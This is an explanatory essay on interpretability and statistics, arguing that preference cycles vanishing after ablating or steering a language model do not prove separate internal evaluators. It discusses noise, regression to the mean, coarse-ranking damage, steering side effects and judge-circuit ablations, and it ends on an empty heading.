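# Why restored transitivity after an internal intervention does not prove a model had several evaluators

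## What is the experiment, and what does it seem to show?

A preference cycle is a set of three or more choices that form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce such cycles when researchers ask them to compare options two at a time. One explanation is that the model contains several evaluators, and that the cycle comes from their disagreement. An evaluator is an internal component that ranks the options by its own criterion and could settle a choice alone. Researchers can also switch off a component in a running model or alter its activity. If the cycles then disappear (restored transitivity, for short), this does not prove that the model had several competing evaluators and that the researchers suppressed one of them, because quite different processes can produce the same result.

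### Choices, triads and cycles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, asked which was morally worse, and allowed only a number as the reply. These pairwise choices are transitive if a model that picks A over B and B over C always picks A over C. When a full set of strict choices is transitive, we can rank the options, or give each one a number so that the higher number wins every comparison. A cycle makes this impossible, because A's number would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

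*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a good example of intransitive preferences in GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should kill. The model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman.

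The smallest place where a cycle can occur is a triad, meaning three options together with the three pairwise choices among them. Counting cyclic triads takes no statistical model. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that goes back to work by the statisticians Kendall and Smith on the reliability of judges. If there are $n$ options and option $i$ wins $s_i$ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triads is

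$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all triads. The sum counts the transitive ones, because every transitive triad has exactly one option that beats the other two. For three options with wins of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 cycles, and with one win each it gives 1 − 0 = 1. A triad is testable when the model has answered all three of its pairs, and the cyclic share is the fraction of testable triads that form a cycle.

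In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models judge long answers to the same questions. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These rates are higher than they would be among all triads, because the study counts a triad as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B wins both of its comparisons, the third choice cannot complete a cycle, so the triad is excluded. Every cycle passes this filter, but a transitive triad passes only if its middle-ranked option is in both of the first two comparisons, which should happen about one time in three. On that assumption, the rates among all triads would be roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%.

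That correction is rough, but the result is close to the rates in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), where four other models averaged between 0.8% and 4.1%. The cycles in that study were spread very unevenly across documents. The median document had none, while between a third and a half of the documents had at least one, and on the worst document nearly a third of one model's triads were cyclic. The moral comparisons of Wasson and colleagues look worse still, though the unit there is a whole set of seven options rather than a triad. Of their 60 sets, 24 fit no single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one. All of these models are some way behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to those systems.

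### How consistent criteria make a cycle

Three criteria can each rank the options consistently and still produce a cycle when combined. The standard example comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | A | B | C |
| Criterion 2 | B | C | A |
| Criterion 3 | C | A | B |

If a majority of the criteria decides each pair, A beats B on criteria 1 and 3, B beats C on criteria 1 and 2, and C beats A on criteria 2 and 3. Each ranking in the table is consistent, but the combined choices form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation further back, to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. They propose that something similar happens in language models, which learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values and then from the feedback of many annotators.

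The criteria have weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1. The total weight favoring A over B is $w_1 + w_3$, B over C is $w_1 + w_2$, and C over A is $w_2 + w_3$, so the cycle appears exactly when every criterion has less than half of the weight. Deleting criterion 3 leaves criteria 1 and 2, which agree on B over C and disagree on the other two pairs. The heavier criterion determines the choice on both of those pairs, so the choices follow its ranking and contain no cycle.

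The experiment relies on this prediction, which holds only under some conditions. If criteria 1 and 2 have equal weight, the pairs they disagree on are ties, and a model that breaks ties by coin flip will produce a cycle again one time in four. A fourth criterion that duplicates the third could also preserve the cycle after the third is removed. So a model with several evaluators may or may not become transitive when it loses one of them.

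It also matters how the model combines the criteria. Suppose that instead of taking a vote, it draws one of the three criteria at random for each question. It then picks A over B two times in three, and does the same for B over C and C over A. The majority of its repeated answers still forms a circle, but a weak one. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in the circle, so under random drawing the probabilities of the three links cannot add up to more than 2. For a model that picks each link nine times in ten, they add up to 2.7, so it cannot be drawing a single criterion at random.

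Two recent tests of the random-drawing idea gave different results. Wasson and colleagues checked whether a mixture of rankings could have produced each of their 60 sets of choice probabilities, and only 13 passed. Chawla and colleagues fitted a looser model, which allows for coin-flip answers, to seven language models on four tasks. In most cases, a mixture of orderings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did, and often better. These results are more or less compatible, because the first test required an exact fit while the second only compared the predictions of several orderings with those of one.

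Neither test examines a model's internals, and Chawla and colleagues say explicitly that they claim no mechanism, only that the choices look *as if* several orderings had produced them. Their results on city populations support this caution. Although these questions have right answers, explaining the choices of four of the seven models still took several orderings. Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, ranked third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings and forty-first in the dominant one. It would be odd to call this persistent mistake about Denver a separate criterion for what makes a city large.

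The link between cycles and the number of evaluators is also weak in the other direction. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single model acting as judge is prone to cycles, and they remove the cycles by pooling the judgments of several models and cleaning up the pooled result. Their evaluators are separate models, so this is not evidence about how many evaluators any one model contains. But it should make readers less inclined to treat cycles as a sign of several evaluators and order as a sign of one.

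### Why people look for separate evaluators

Much of the interest comes from shard theory, an account of values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes human values as influences on decisions that are built up by rewarding events and activated by particular contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led there. Over time the person develops something like a friendship shard, which is active around friends and inactive elsewhere. Language models are also trained partly by reward, so it is easy to apply the same account to them. An episode of the interview podcast AXRP (2023) with Pope framed the question for advanced AI as one between coherent optimisation and a "mishmash of contextually activated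 desires". On the second view, cyclic preferences are to be expected, because comparing A with B activates one desire, B with C another, and C with A a third. Each preference in the cycle can be firm, because one desire decides it without a vote among them all. An obvious experiment is therefore to switch off one shard and see what happens to the cycles, although shard theory can't establish what a particular model contains.

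### Ablation and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which its layers update in turn. This list is called the activation, $h$. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, it has 5,376 entries. A direction $v$ is a vector with the same number of entries, scaled to length 1, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how much of that direction the activation contains. Researchers use directions because models seem to store many properties this way, with a larger $h \cdot v$ meaning more of the property.

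Ablation means removing an internal component or direction. For a component, researchers set its output to zero or to its average. For a direction, they project it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

After this step $h' \cdot v = 0$, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was. Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $c$ steers the opposite way. Steering adds the same amount to every token, whether or not the model was using the direction, while projection removes however much of the direction is present, which may be a lot for one token and nothing for the next.

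Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, show how strong steering can be. They had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to carry out, used many such choices to compute a score for how much the model favoured each task, and fitted a direction that predicts the score from the activations. Then they added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. With the steering strength $c$ at 6% of the typical size of an activation, the model picked the boosted task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the sign, it picked that task about 1% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect. These served as a matched control, which is an intervention of equal size, place and kind on something that should be irrelevant.

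### The experiment, step by step

1. Researchers pick a set of options and ask the model about every pair, in both orders and in several wordings. They count the cyclic triads.
2. They pick a suspected evaluator, for instance a direction that predicts how options score on one criterion.
3. They ablate it, or steer along it, and leave the rest of the model alone.
4. They ask about the same pairs again, in the same way.
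5. They count the cyclic triads again and compare.

A fair comparison also requires researchers to pool the answers in the same way before and after the intervention. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over twelve versions of the task, four of the five models came out perfectly transitive without any intervention. The averaged rankings matched none of those models' individual sets of choices. A team that pooled more answers after an intervention than before it could therefore restore transitivity by averaging alone.

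Suppose the count falls from forty cycles to none. This is what would happen if the cycles came from several competing evaluators and the intervention switched one of them off. The result therefore seems to show that the model had several competing evaluators and that the intervention switched one off.

Inferring several evaluators from restored transitivity is affirming the consequent. Similarly, a fever that drops after a course of antibiotics doesn't prove a bacterial infection, since most viral fevers drop within the same few days anyway. Restored transitivity can still be evidence for several evaluators, but only to the extent that it would be less likely under other explanations. Some cycles come and go by chance. The intervention may have damaged the model so broadly that it now chooses by a simple cue, such as an option's length or position, and some of these rules give perfectly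 transitive choices. The intervention may also have changed something other than its target. Or the model may have had a single evaluator that produces cycles by itself. If one of these explanations would make the loss of cycles just as likely, the result gives no reason to favor several evaluators over it.

A second gap lies between what an ablation can establish and what calling a component an "evaluator" implies. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), a study on a different subject, treats a set of internal features as necessary for a behaviour if suppressing it degrades the behaviour, sufficient if activating it improves the behaviour, and specific if matched random interventions do not have the same effect. In these terms, an ablation that removes the cycles suggests that the component was necessary for them, and adding a matched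 control may also suggest that the effect was specific. But an evaluator has to rank the options and be able to settle a choice alone, and the inference needs at least two such components. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models pick among equally valid numbers, makes the related point that a successful intervention identifies a place from which one can control the behaviour, but does not establish how much of the model's natural behaviour it explains.

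The ranking that appears after an ablation does not close this gap either, because a process with no moral content can also produce an ordering. For this reason, Wasson and colleagues treat transitive choices as necessary but not sufficient for the claim that a model weighs moral values.

### Has anyone run it?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this exact experiment, which would intervene on a suspected evaluator and count cycles before and after. Evidence on the inference has to come from studies that count cycles in unmodified models, studies that intervene on choice but measure something other than cycles, and the mathematics of rankings.

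The nearest thing is a second experiment by Gilg and colleagues. They took the direction that controls Gemma's choices so well under steering, projected it out of every token, and asked for the pairwise choices again. The model's usual choice stayed the same on 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at the layer where steering works best. Removing random directions changed more choices, with agreement between 75 and 96%. They did not report cycles. They favor the interpretation that the model spreads the computation of a choice over many directions and can do without this one. Steering and ablation on the same suspected evaluator may well give opposite results, because a direction can decide nearly every choice when researchers add it and still make almost no difference when they remove it.

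## How many cycles would vanish by chance?

A cycle depends on three choices, and changing any one of them removes it. Almost any disturbance will therefore remove some cycles, whether or not it affects an evaluator.

### Breaking and making cycles

Each of the three choices in a triad can go two ways, which gives eight possible outcomes. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995, *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*). A model that answered by coin flip would therefore produce a cycle in one triad out of four on average.

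Suppose that an intervention reverses each choice with probability $f$, independently of the others and regardless of the options. (General damage to a model might do something like this.) Reversing one or two of the choices in a cycle gives a ranking. The triad stays cyclic only if no choice changes, or if all three do and the circle runs the other way. So a given cycle vanishes with probability

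$$1 - (1-f)^3 - f^3 = 3f(1-f)$$

This is 27% at $f = 0.1$ and 75% at $f = 0.5$, where the model is flipping coins.

Reversals also create cycles. In a triad with A over B, B over C and A over C, reversing only the last choice creates a cycle, with probability $f(1-f)^2$. Reversing the first two and keeping the last creates a cycle in the other direction, with probability $f^2(1-f)$. The total probability is $f(1-f)$, or 9% at $f = 0.1$.

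A cycle is therefore three times as likely to vanish as a transitive triad is to become one. But there are usually far more than three transitive triads for every cycle. If the cyclic share was $q$ before the intervention, afterwards we should expect

$$q\,[1 - 3f(1-f)] + (1-q)\,f(1-f) = q + f(1-f)(1 - 4q)$$

The term $1 - 4q$ is positive when $q$ is below one quarter and negative when $q$ is above it. So random reversals move the cyclic share towards one quarter from either side, and at $f = 0.5$ the share equals one quarter.

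### Twenty options and 57 cycles

Twenty options form 190 pairs and 1,140 triads. Suppose 57 of the triads, or 5%, are cyclic. This is realistic, since two of the three judges that Jahan and colleagues tested have shares near 5% after the rough correction to all triads.

| Chance of reversal $f$ | Old cycles that vanish | New cycles | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 21 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 97 | 139 |
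| 0.5 | 43 | 271 | 285 |

At $f = 0.1$, an experimenter who rechecks only the original 57 cycles finds about 42 of them left and reports that the intervention removed more than a quarter. But the total has risen from 57 to about 139, so the model's choices have become much less consistent. The rechecked count falls because those triads were picked for being cyclic, so their cyclic share starts at 100% and, by the formula, moves down towards one quarter.

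The fewer cycles a team follows, the more likely it is that all of them will vanish by chance. If a team follows three cycles that have no pair in common, an intervention that makes the model choose at random between the items in each pair will remove all three 42% of the time. But independent reversals are a poor explanation for a drop from 57 cycles to none across all 1,140 triads, because they should have increased the total.

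The assumption that every choice is equally likely to be reversed is a simplification. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which treats most cycles in the verdicts of model judges as noise to filter out, makes a similar assumption and acknowledges that real error rates vary with the difficulty of the comparison. The number of new cycles depends on which choices are reversed. If a model has a perfectly consistent ranking of 20 options and we reverse its choice between two neighbours, they swap places and no cycle appears. If we reverse its choice between the first and the last, each of the 18 options in between forms a cycle with those two. An intervention that reverses only close choices would create far fewer than 97 new cycles, so the experimenter has to count them rather than rely on the formula.

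### How often models change their answers

A model can reverse its choices without any intervention, because it normally picks its words with some randomness. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, gave three recent OpenAI models the same multiple-choice exam questions twice, with the options in the same order. The models changed 1.7%, 6.2% and 16.8% of their answers. These questions had four options rather than two, so the rates are only a rough guide to pairwise choices. If $f$ took these values, between 5% and 42% of cycles would vanish without any intervention.

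In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small, older OpenAI models each compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority verdict on the same pair. These reversals were concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median reversal rate was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 pairs were above 20% for each. The order of the two answers varied at random, so position may account for some of the reversals. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) to zero cut the average rate to 2.8% and 7.9% for the two models.

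### Why cycles fade on a second asking

The formula treats the model's first answers as its settled ones. If some of those answers are errors, the cycles caused by the errors will disappear faster than the formula predicts.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, distinguishes people's true preferences from their answers, which can differ because people misread a question or press the wrong button. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, someone asked the same question twice will reverse their answer when exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. An error rate of 10% therefore gives 18% reversals. Researchers can also estimate the error rate from the reversals.

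A model with one perfect ranking of 20 options and an error rate of 10% has no true cycles, but each triad looks cyclic with probability 0.1 × 0.9, so the first round of questions yields about 103 cycles. In a second round, only about nine of those reappear, because the new errors are independent of the old ones. About 93 new cycles also appear, so the total stays near 103. So 91% of the original cycles vanish even though the model has not changed.

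With an 18% reversal rate, the formula would have predicted a loss of only 44% of the cycles. That is too low because the formula assumes that the choices in a cycle are no more likely to reverse than any others. But many of these cycles exist only because of one wrong answer, which the model will correct nine times out of ten.

This is an example of regression to the mean. An extreme first measurement is usually followed by a less extreme one, because the first was partly due to chance. People often see a doctor when their symptoms are at their worst, so they tend to improve afterwards even if the treatment is useless. Similarly, if researchers pick cycles because they appeared once, some of those cycles will have appeared by chance.

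Human choices show the same turnover. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) reports the answers of 100 people who chose twice between each pair of three gambles. In the first round, 59 people's choices formed a cycle. In the second, 25 of those 59 gave transitive choices, while 23 people who had been transitive now gave a cycle, so the total only fell from 59 to 57. If someone had given these people a pill between the rounds and followed only the original 59, the pill would have seemed to cure 42% of them. The participants ranked the three gambles between the rounds, which may have affected their later choices but evidently did not make the group more transitive.

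The cycles were probably not all noise. Using a model that fitted this set of gambles rather badly, Birnbaum estimated that about half of the people truly had the circular preference that all 59 had shown in the first round. He estimated that another 37% had the opposite circular preference, though this figure was so uncertain that the true share could be zero. An error can also hide a real cycle, so some of the 23 new ones may have been there all along. Chawla and colleagues likewise found more intransitivity in seven open language models than noise around a single ranking would produce, even when they held the wording and order of the questions fixed. A batch of cycles from one round of questions is likely to include both real cycles and cycles produced by noise.

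Standard statistical analysis may not reveal the problem. In Yu and Chen (2015), *The need to control for regression to the mean*, 13 students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces, then rated them again half an hour later. The students believed that the screen was also displaying other people's average rating, but that they could not see it. In the usual analysis, their second ratings had moved significantly towards these invisible averages. The computer had set the averages relative to each student's first rating, so faces with a high first rating were more likely to get a lower average. High ratings tend to fall the second time anyway. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, the effect disappeared.

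### Checks

An experimenter should first ask all the questions again without intervening, preferably several times. This shows how many cycles vanish and appear on their own, and the intervention has to remove more cycles than vanish without it. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, on trials of pain treatments, likewise suggests repeated measurements before treatment, in case patients enter during a flare-up. The experimenter should then directly compare the change with the intervention to the change without it. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against inferring a difference just because one change was significant and the other was not.

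When an open model runs locally at temperature zero, its answers may repeat almost exactly, so re-asking may show no reversals even when two options are nearly tied. A slight change of any kind may still reverse the model's choice between them. When Yagubyan replaced the instructions with an equivalent wording, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. The repeated baseline should therefore vary the wording as well. Chawla and colleagues' procedure would work here because it asks about every pair in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples of each.

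Researchers who want to study particular cycles should select them on one half of the repeated answers and test them on the other. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend this kind of split because selecting and testing on the same data turns noise into an apparent effect. In the example with 103 false cycles, only about nine of them would appear in the second half before any intervention, so any fall should be measured from that number. The same split should cover every other choice that researchers make by looking at the results. A team that tries 200 components and reports the one with the largest drop has also selected for noise, as has a team that picks the set of options with the most cycles.

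Selecting cycles in which all three choices are stable is better still. Maas and colleagues argue that these are more likely to be genuine. If a person gives their true preference 80% of the time, they are 1,024 times as likely to give it five times out of five as to give the opposite answer five times out of five. In Yagubyan's data, a majority over 11 askings was enough, on average, to match the majority over 50 in 95% of cases, though close pairs needed many more. With 20 options, asking about each pair 11 times means 2,090 questions a round, which takes little compute.

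The main result should be a count over all triads, with new cycles reported beside the vanished ones. The formula based on each option's number of wins gives only the total number of cycles, so researchers also need to compare each triad before and after the intervention. If 15 of the original 57 cycles vanish, the finding is very different when 97 new cycles appear than when none do.

The last check is how much evidence 57 cycles provide. With 20 options, every choice belongs to 18 triads, so a few choices can create many cycles. Reversing just four choices in a perfect ranking (first against last, second against second-to-last, and so on) creates 60 cycles, by the formula for wins. An intervention that happened to switch those four choices back would remove all 60, and a statistical test that treated them as 60 independent successes would greatly overstate the evidence. Lazic (2010), in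 *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, discusses this error of treating related observations as independent, and found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*.

The remedy is to resample options rather than triads. The experimenter draws 20 options at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and computes the cyclic share before and after the intervention for the triads of distinct options in that draw. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the change in cyclic share depends on which options were in the set. With only 20 options the range will probably be wide, so it is worth repeating the experiment on several separate sets.

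## Can general damage make a model's choices look consistent?

An intervention can leave a model unable to tell similar options apart but still able to separate very good options from very bad ones. This kind of damage may remove the model's cycles, whereas damage that reverses choices at random pushes the cyclic share up towards one quarter.

### Coarse rankings

Suppose the options are 20 acts of wrongdoing. A damaged model sorts them into a few levels of seriousness, always picks the act from the more serious level, and flips a coin when both acts are on the same level. A triad that spans two or three levels can't be cyclic. If two acts share a level, the third either beats both or loses to both, and if all three are on different levels, the levels settle every choice. Cycles can therefore occur only within a level, where one triad in four is cyclic on average. With $k$ levels of equal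 size, the expected number of cycles is

$$\frac{k}{4}\binom{20/k}{3}$$

| Levels | Pairs the model guesses (of 190) | Expected cycles (of 1,140 triads) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 285 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The undamaged model in the earlier example had 57 cycles. Damage that left it with two levels would hardly change the count, but damage that left it with four would cut it to about 10. A team could easily mistake this drop for the removal of an evaluator, even though the model would now be guessing on a fifth of the pairs.

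Choices look least consistent when the model breaks ties by coin flip. If it instead settles every tie by the same cue, such as the length of the description, its choices within each level also form a ranking, and no cycles remain.

The undamaged model might have had more cycles because it registered more details. For example, three thefts could differ in the sum stolen, the poverty of the victim and the breach of trust, and these considerations could form a Condorcet cycle. A damaged model that registers only "theft" can't distinguish the three cases, so the cycle disappears even though the damage didn't target any particular evaluator.

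### Patients with frontal damage

Neuroscientists have met a similar problem, with brain damage that increased the number of cycles. Fellows and Farah (2007), Camille and colleagues (2011) and Henri-Bhargava and colleagues (2012) all reported that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe made more cyclic choices. This region is low in the front of the brain, near the midline, and its activity rises with how much a person values an option. The results could mean that people need this region to have consistent preferences. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested another possibility, that the patients always follow some ranking but the ranking varies more from moment to moment.

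The study compared 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone chose between two artworks, two chocolate bar brands or two gambles at a time. In each category, five options formed ten pairs, and each pair came up 15 times. Another 10 or 11 options formed pairs that came up only once. The options were deliberately close in value, which makes it hard to be consistent.

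The repeated choices allow a better test than counting cycles. If a person follows a ranking on every question, but possibly a different one each time, then any three options must satisfy

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

This is the limit given earlier for a model that picks one criterion at random for each question, with $1 - P(A \text{ over } C)$ in place of $P(C \text{ over } A)$.

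None of the ventromedial patients significantly violated the inequalities in 39 tests. The other patients had one violation in 30 tests, and the healthy people had five in 60. On the pairs that came up once, however, Yu and colleagues classed 9.93% of the ventromedial patients' choices as cyclic, compared with 5.71% for healthy people. They counted a choice as cyclic if it went against the person's overall ranking, so these are shares of choices rather than triads. The three patients with the clearest excess of cyclic choices satisfied the inequalities in all three categories.

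These results are compatible because noise alone produces many cycles. If someone ranks A above B and B above C but picks the preferred option in each pair only 60% of the time, the left side of the inequality is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, far below the limit. Yet if we ask about each pair once, the answers form a cycle 24% of the time. Yu and colleagues' analysis of response times also pointed to noise. They fitted a model in which evidence for an option builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold, and the ventromedial patients differed from the other groups only in how uneven the build-up was.

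Patients with frontal damage outside the ventromedial region made almost as many cyclic choices (9.09%) as the ventromedial patients, though their response times showed no sign of extra noise. The researchers suggest that the gambles may explain this, since other frontal regions help with decisions about risk. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), a review of the lesion literature, accepts the interpretation that preferences are variable but transitive, and adds that ventromedial damage has small effects on consistency that do not always appear.

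Noise in valuation also seems to make healthy people's choices less consistent. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) had 33 people choose among lotteries in a brain scanner. Activity in regions that track value was higher during the most inconsistent choices, so the researchers proposed that inconsistency comes partly from noise in the computation of value. The typical participant's choices contained 59 violations of consistency, compared with more than 4,500 for a typical simulated person who chose at random.

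The number of cycles depends on both how noisy the choices are and how they are structured, and an intervention can change the number through either. If a model has a single ranking and its cycles come from noise, steering that makes it answer more decisively will remove them.

The inequalities have a weakness of their own, because noise makes them easier to satisfy. Someone with a true circular preference who makes each choice in the cycle 90% of the time fails the test. If damage lowers that rate to 60%, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the person passes. This may have helped the ventromedial patients, the noisiest group, pass more often than healthy people did. A team that replaces the cycle count with this test should check that the model's choices are still decisive after the intervention.

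### What steering costs

Steering tends to change more than its target. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, express a chosen concept in their replies. Most methods steer activations, and the others use prompts or further training. The study measured eleven side effects: seven on competence (relevance, fluency, knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, mathematics and following exact instructions), two on social bias, and two on how the model handles harmful and harmless requests.

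A-PSR, one of the most effective steering methods, raised the expression of the concept by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its side effects on the eleven measures averaged 11% of each measure's range on the smaller model and 12% on the larger. No steering method increased expression of the concept more than prompting did without also causing worse side effects. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect.

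An average loss of 12% could mean a modest loss in every ability, or the near-total loss of one and little change in the rest. The methods also ranked differently from one measure to another, so the average is a poor guide to any single ability. Weak steering sometimes improved performance on a measure, and a model that becomes more accurate in general will also make fewer of the errors that produce cycles.

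Side effects also depend on the prompts. One simple method steers along the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples. On the smaller model, it lowered fluency, scored out of 2, by 0.26 points for English prompts and by an average of 0.58 points for prompts in four other languages. Its effect on the steered concept was about the same in both cases. Testing a steered model on a standard benchmark may therefore miss damage that appears only on the questions used to count cycles.

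None of the eleven measures counts cycles, so the suite shows how much general damage to expect and leaves open what that damage does to transitivity. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a way to separate a change in what a model prefers from a loss of competence. Suppose the model gives probability $P_A$ to one reply and $P_B$ to the opposite reply, and the remaining probability goes to everything else that it could write. Then

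$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{P_A}{P_B} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{P_A + P_B}{1 - P_A - P_B}$$

Preference measures which of the two replies the model leans towards, and utility measures how likely it is to give either of them. In the models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as Xu and colleagues steered harder in either direction. Preference rose in a straight line at first and then levelled off.

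Some invented numbers show what the two measures can and can't detect:

| Model | $P_A$ | $P_B$ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| Mostly writes something else | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.69 | −2.31 |
| Can't tell A from B | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 2.20 |

If the experimenter checks only whether A or B is more likely, the second model seems undamaged, but its utility score reveals the damage. The third model has perfect utility because it still replies with A or B as often as before, although it can hardly compare them. The experimenter can therefore use utility to detect a model that has stopped answering the question, but needs questions with right answers to detect one that has lost the ability to make fine comparisons.

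### Removing a judging circuit

The most relevant evidence on what an ablation damages comes from Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They searched five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, for the part of each model that makes judgments. The models rated texts from 1 to 5 on five tasks, such as how grammatical a sentence was or how helpful a reply was.

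For each task, the researchers built pairs of prompts with the same wording and length whose contents deserved opposite ratings, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference in rating:

$$\text{score} = (S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla R$$

Here $S$ is the output of the connection's first component on each of the two prompts. $\nabla R$ measures how strongly the rating responds to a small change in the second component's input. Feldhus and colleagues kept the connections with the largest scores, usually the top 200. They repeated the search with a version of the task that asked for a category, such as yes or no, instead of a number. The connections that appeared in both searches formed the shared judging circuit.

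The ratings seemed to depend on relatively few connections. The researchers ran each model on one prompt of a pair and set the top connections to their values from the other prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, doing this for at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

The researchers then disabled the circuit's connections one after another. The model's accuracy stayed high at first and then collapsed. The paper's abstract attributes the collapse to setting components to zero, but the detailed experiment replaced their values with those from the opposite prompt. These values can push the model towards the opposite rating, so the drop in accuracy may overstate how much ability the model lost.

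Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the circuit also carried general knowledge by setting its components to zero. These were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. As a control, they zeroed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads and MLPs outside the circuit, using three random sets per model. In four of the five models, zeroing the circuit did less damage than the random control on all the main knowledge tests, with one exception. The researchers call these four models modular, meaning their judgment is fairly separate from their knowledge.

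Qwen2.5-7B is one of the four. Its circuit contained one head and nine MLPs, about a third of all the MLPs in the model. These are its scores in percent:

| Test | Guessing | Unmodified | Circuit zeroed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge, four options | 25 | 78 | 48 | 20.3 |
| Abstract algebra, four options | 25 | 56 | 25 | 20.7 |
| Physics, four options | 25 | 53 | 38 | 23.0 |
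| Reasoning, yes or no | 50 | 66.5 | 58 | 47.2 |
| Claims, true or false | 50 | 81.5 | 84 | 48.0 |
| Completing a fact, no options | about 0 | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The ablation did less damage than the random control, but it still did a lot. The clinical score fell by 30 points, more than halfway to the level of guessing, and the algebra score fell all the way to that level. The model also lost about nine tenths of its ability to complete facts. The paper's claim that recall never dropped in the Qwen models is true only relative to the random control. If this ablation had also removed preference cycles, general damage would be a serious explanation, despite the label "modular".

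The random control exaggerates the circuit's precision because it damaged the model so badly. It left Qwen2.5-7B at or near guessing on every test, and almost any ablation looks precise by comparison. The control matched the circuit in the number and kind of components but not in their location. The circuits lie mostly in the middle and late layers, while the random sets could come from anywhere else in the model. Zeroing an early MLP can corrupt the input to every later layer, which may explain some of the damage.

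Averages over three random sets can also mislead. For Qwen2.5-14B, the control had a mean of 63% on the clinical test and a standard deviation of 31 points. Scores of 85, 85 and 19 would give almost exactly those figures. In that case, two of the random ablations would have done little damage and the third severe damage, so the average would not describe any of them.

In the fifth model, Gemma-3-12B, zeroing three attention heads from its circuit lowered scores on the four-option tests by 14 to 18 points, while zeroing three random heads had almost no effect. Zeroing the circuit heads left scores on true-or-false claims, yes-or-no reasoning and completing facts almost unchanged. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost some of its ability to pick the best answer from a list. A preference experiment depends on a similar ability, and a test of factual recall would not have revealed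 the loss.

### Checks

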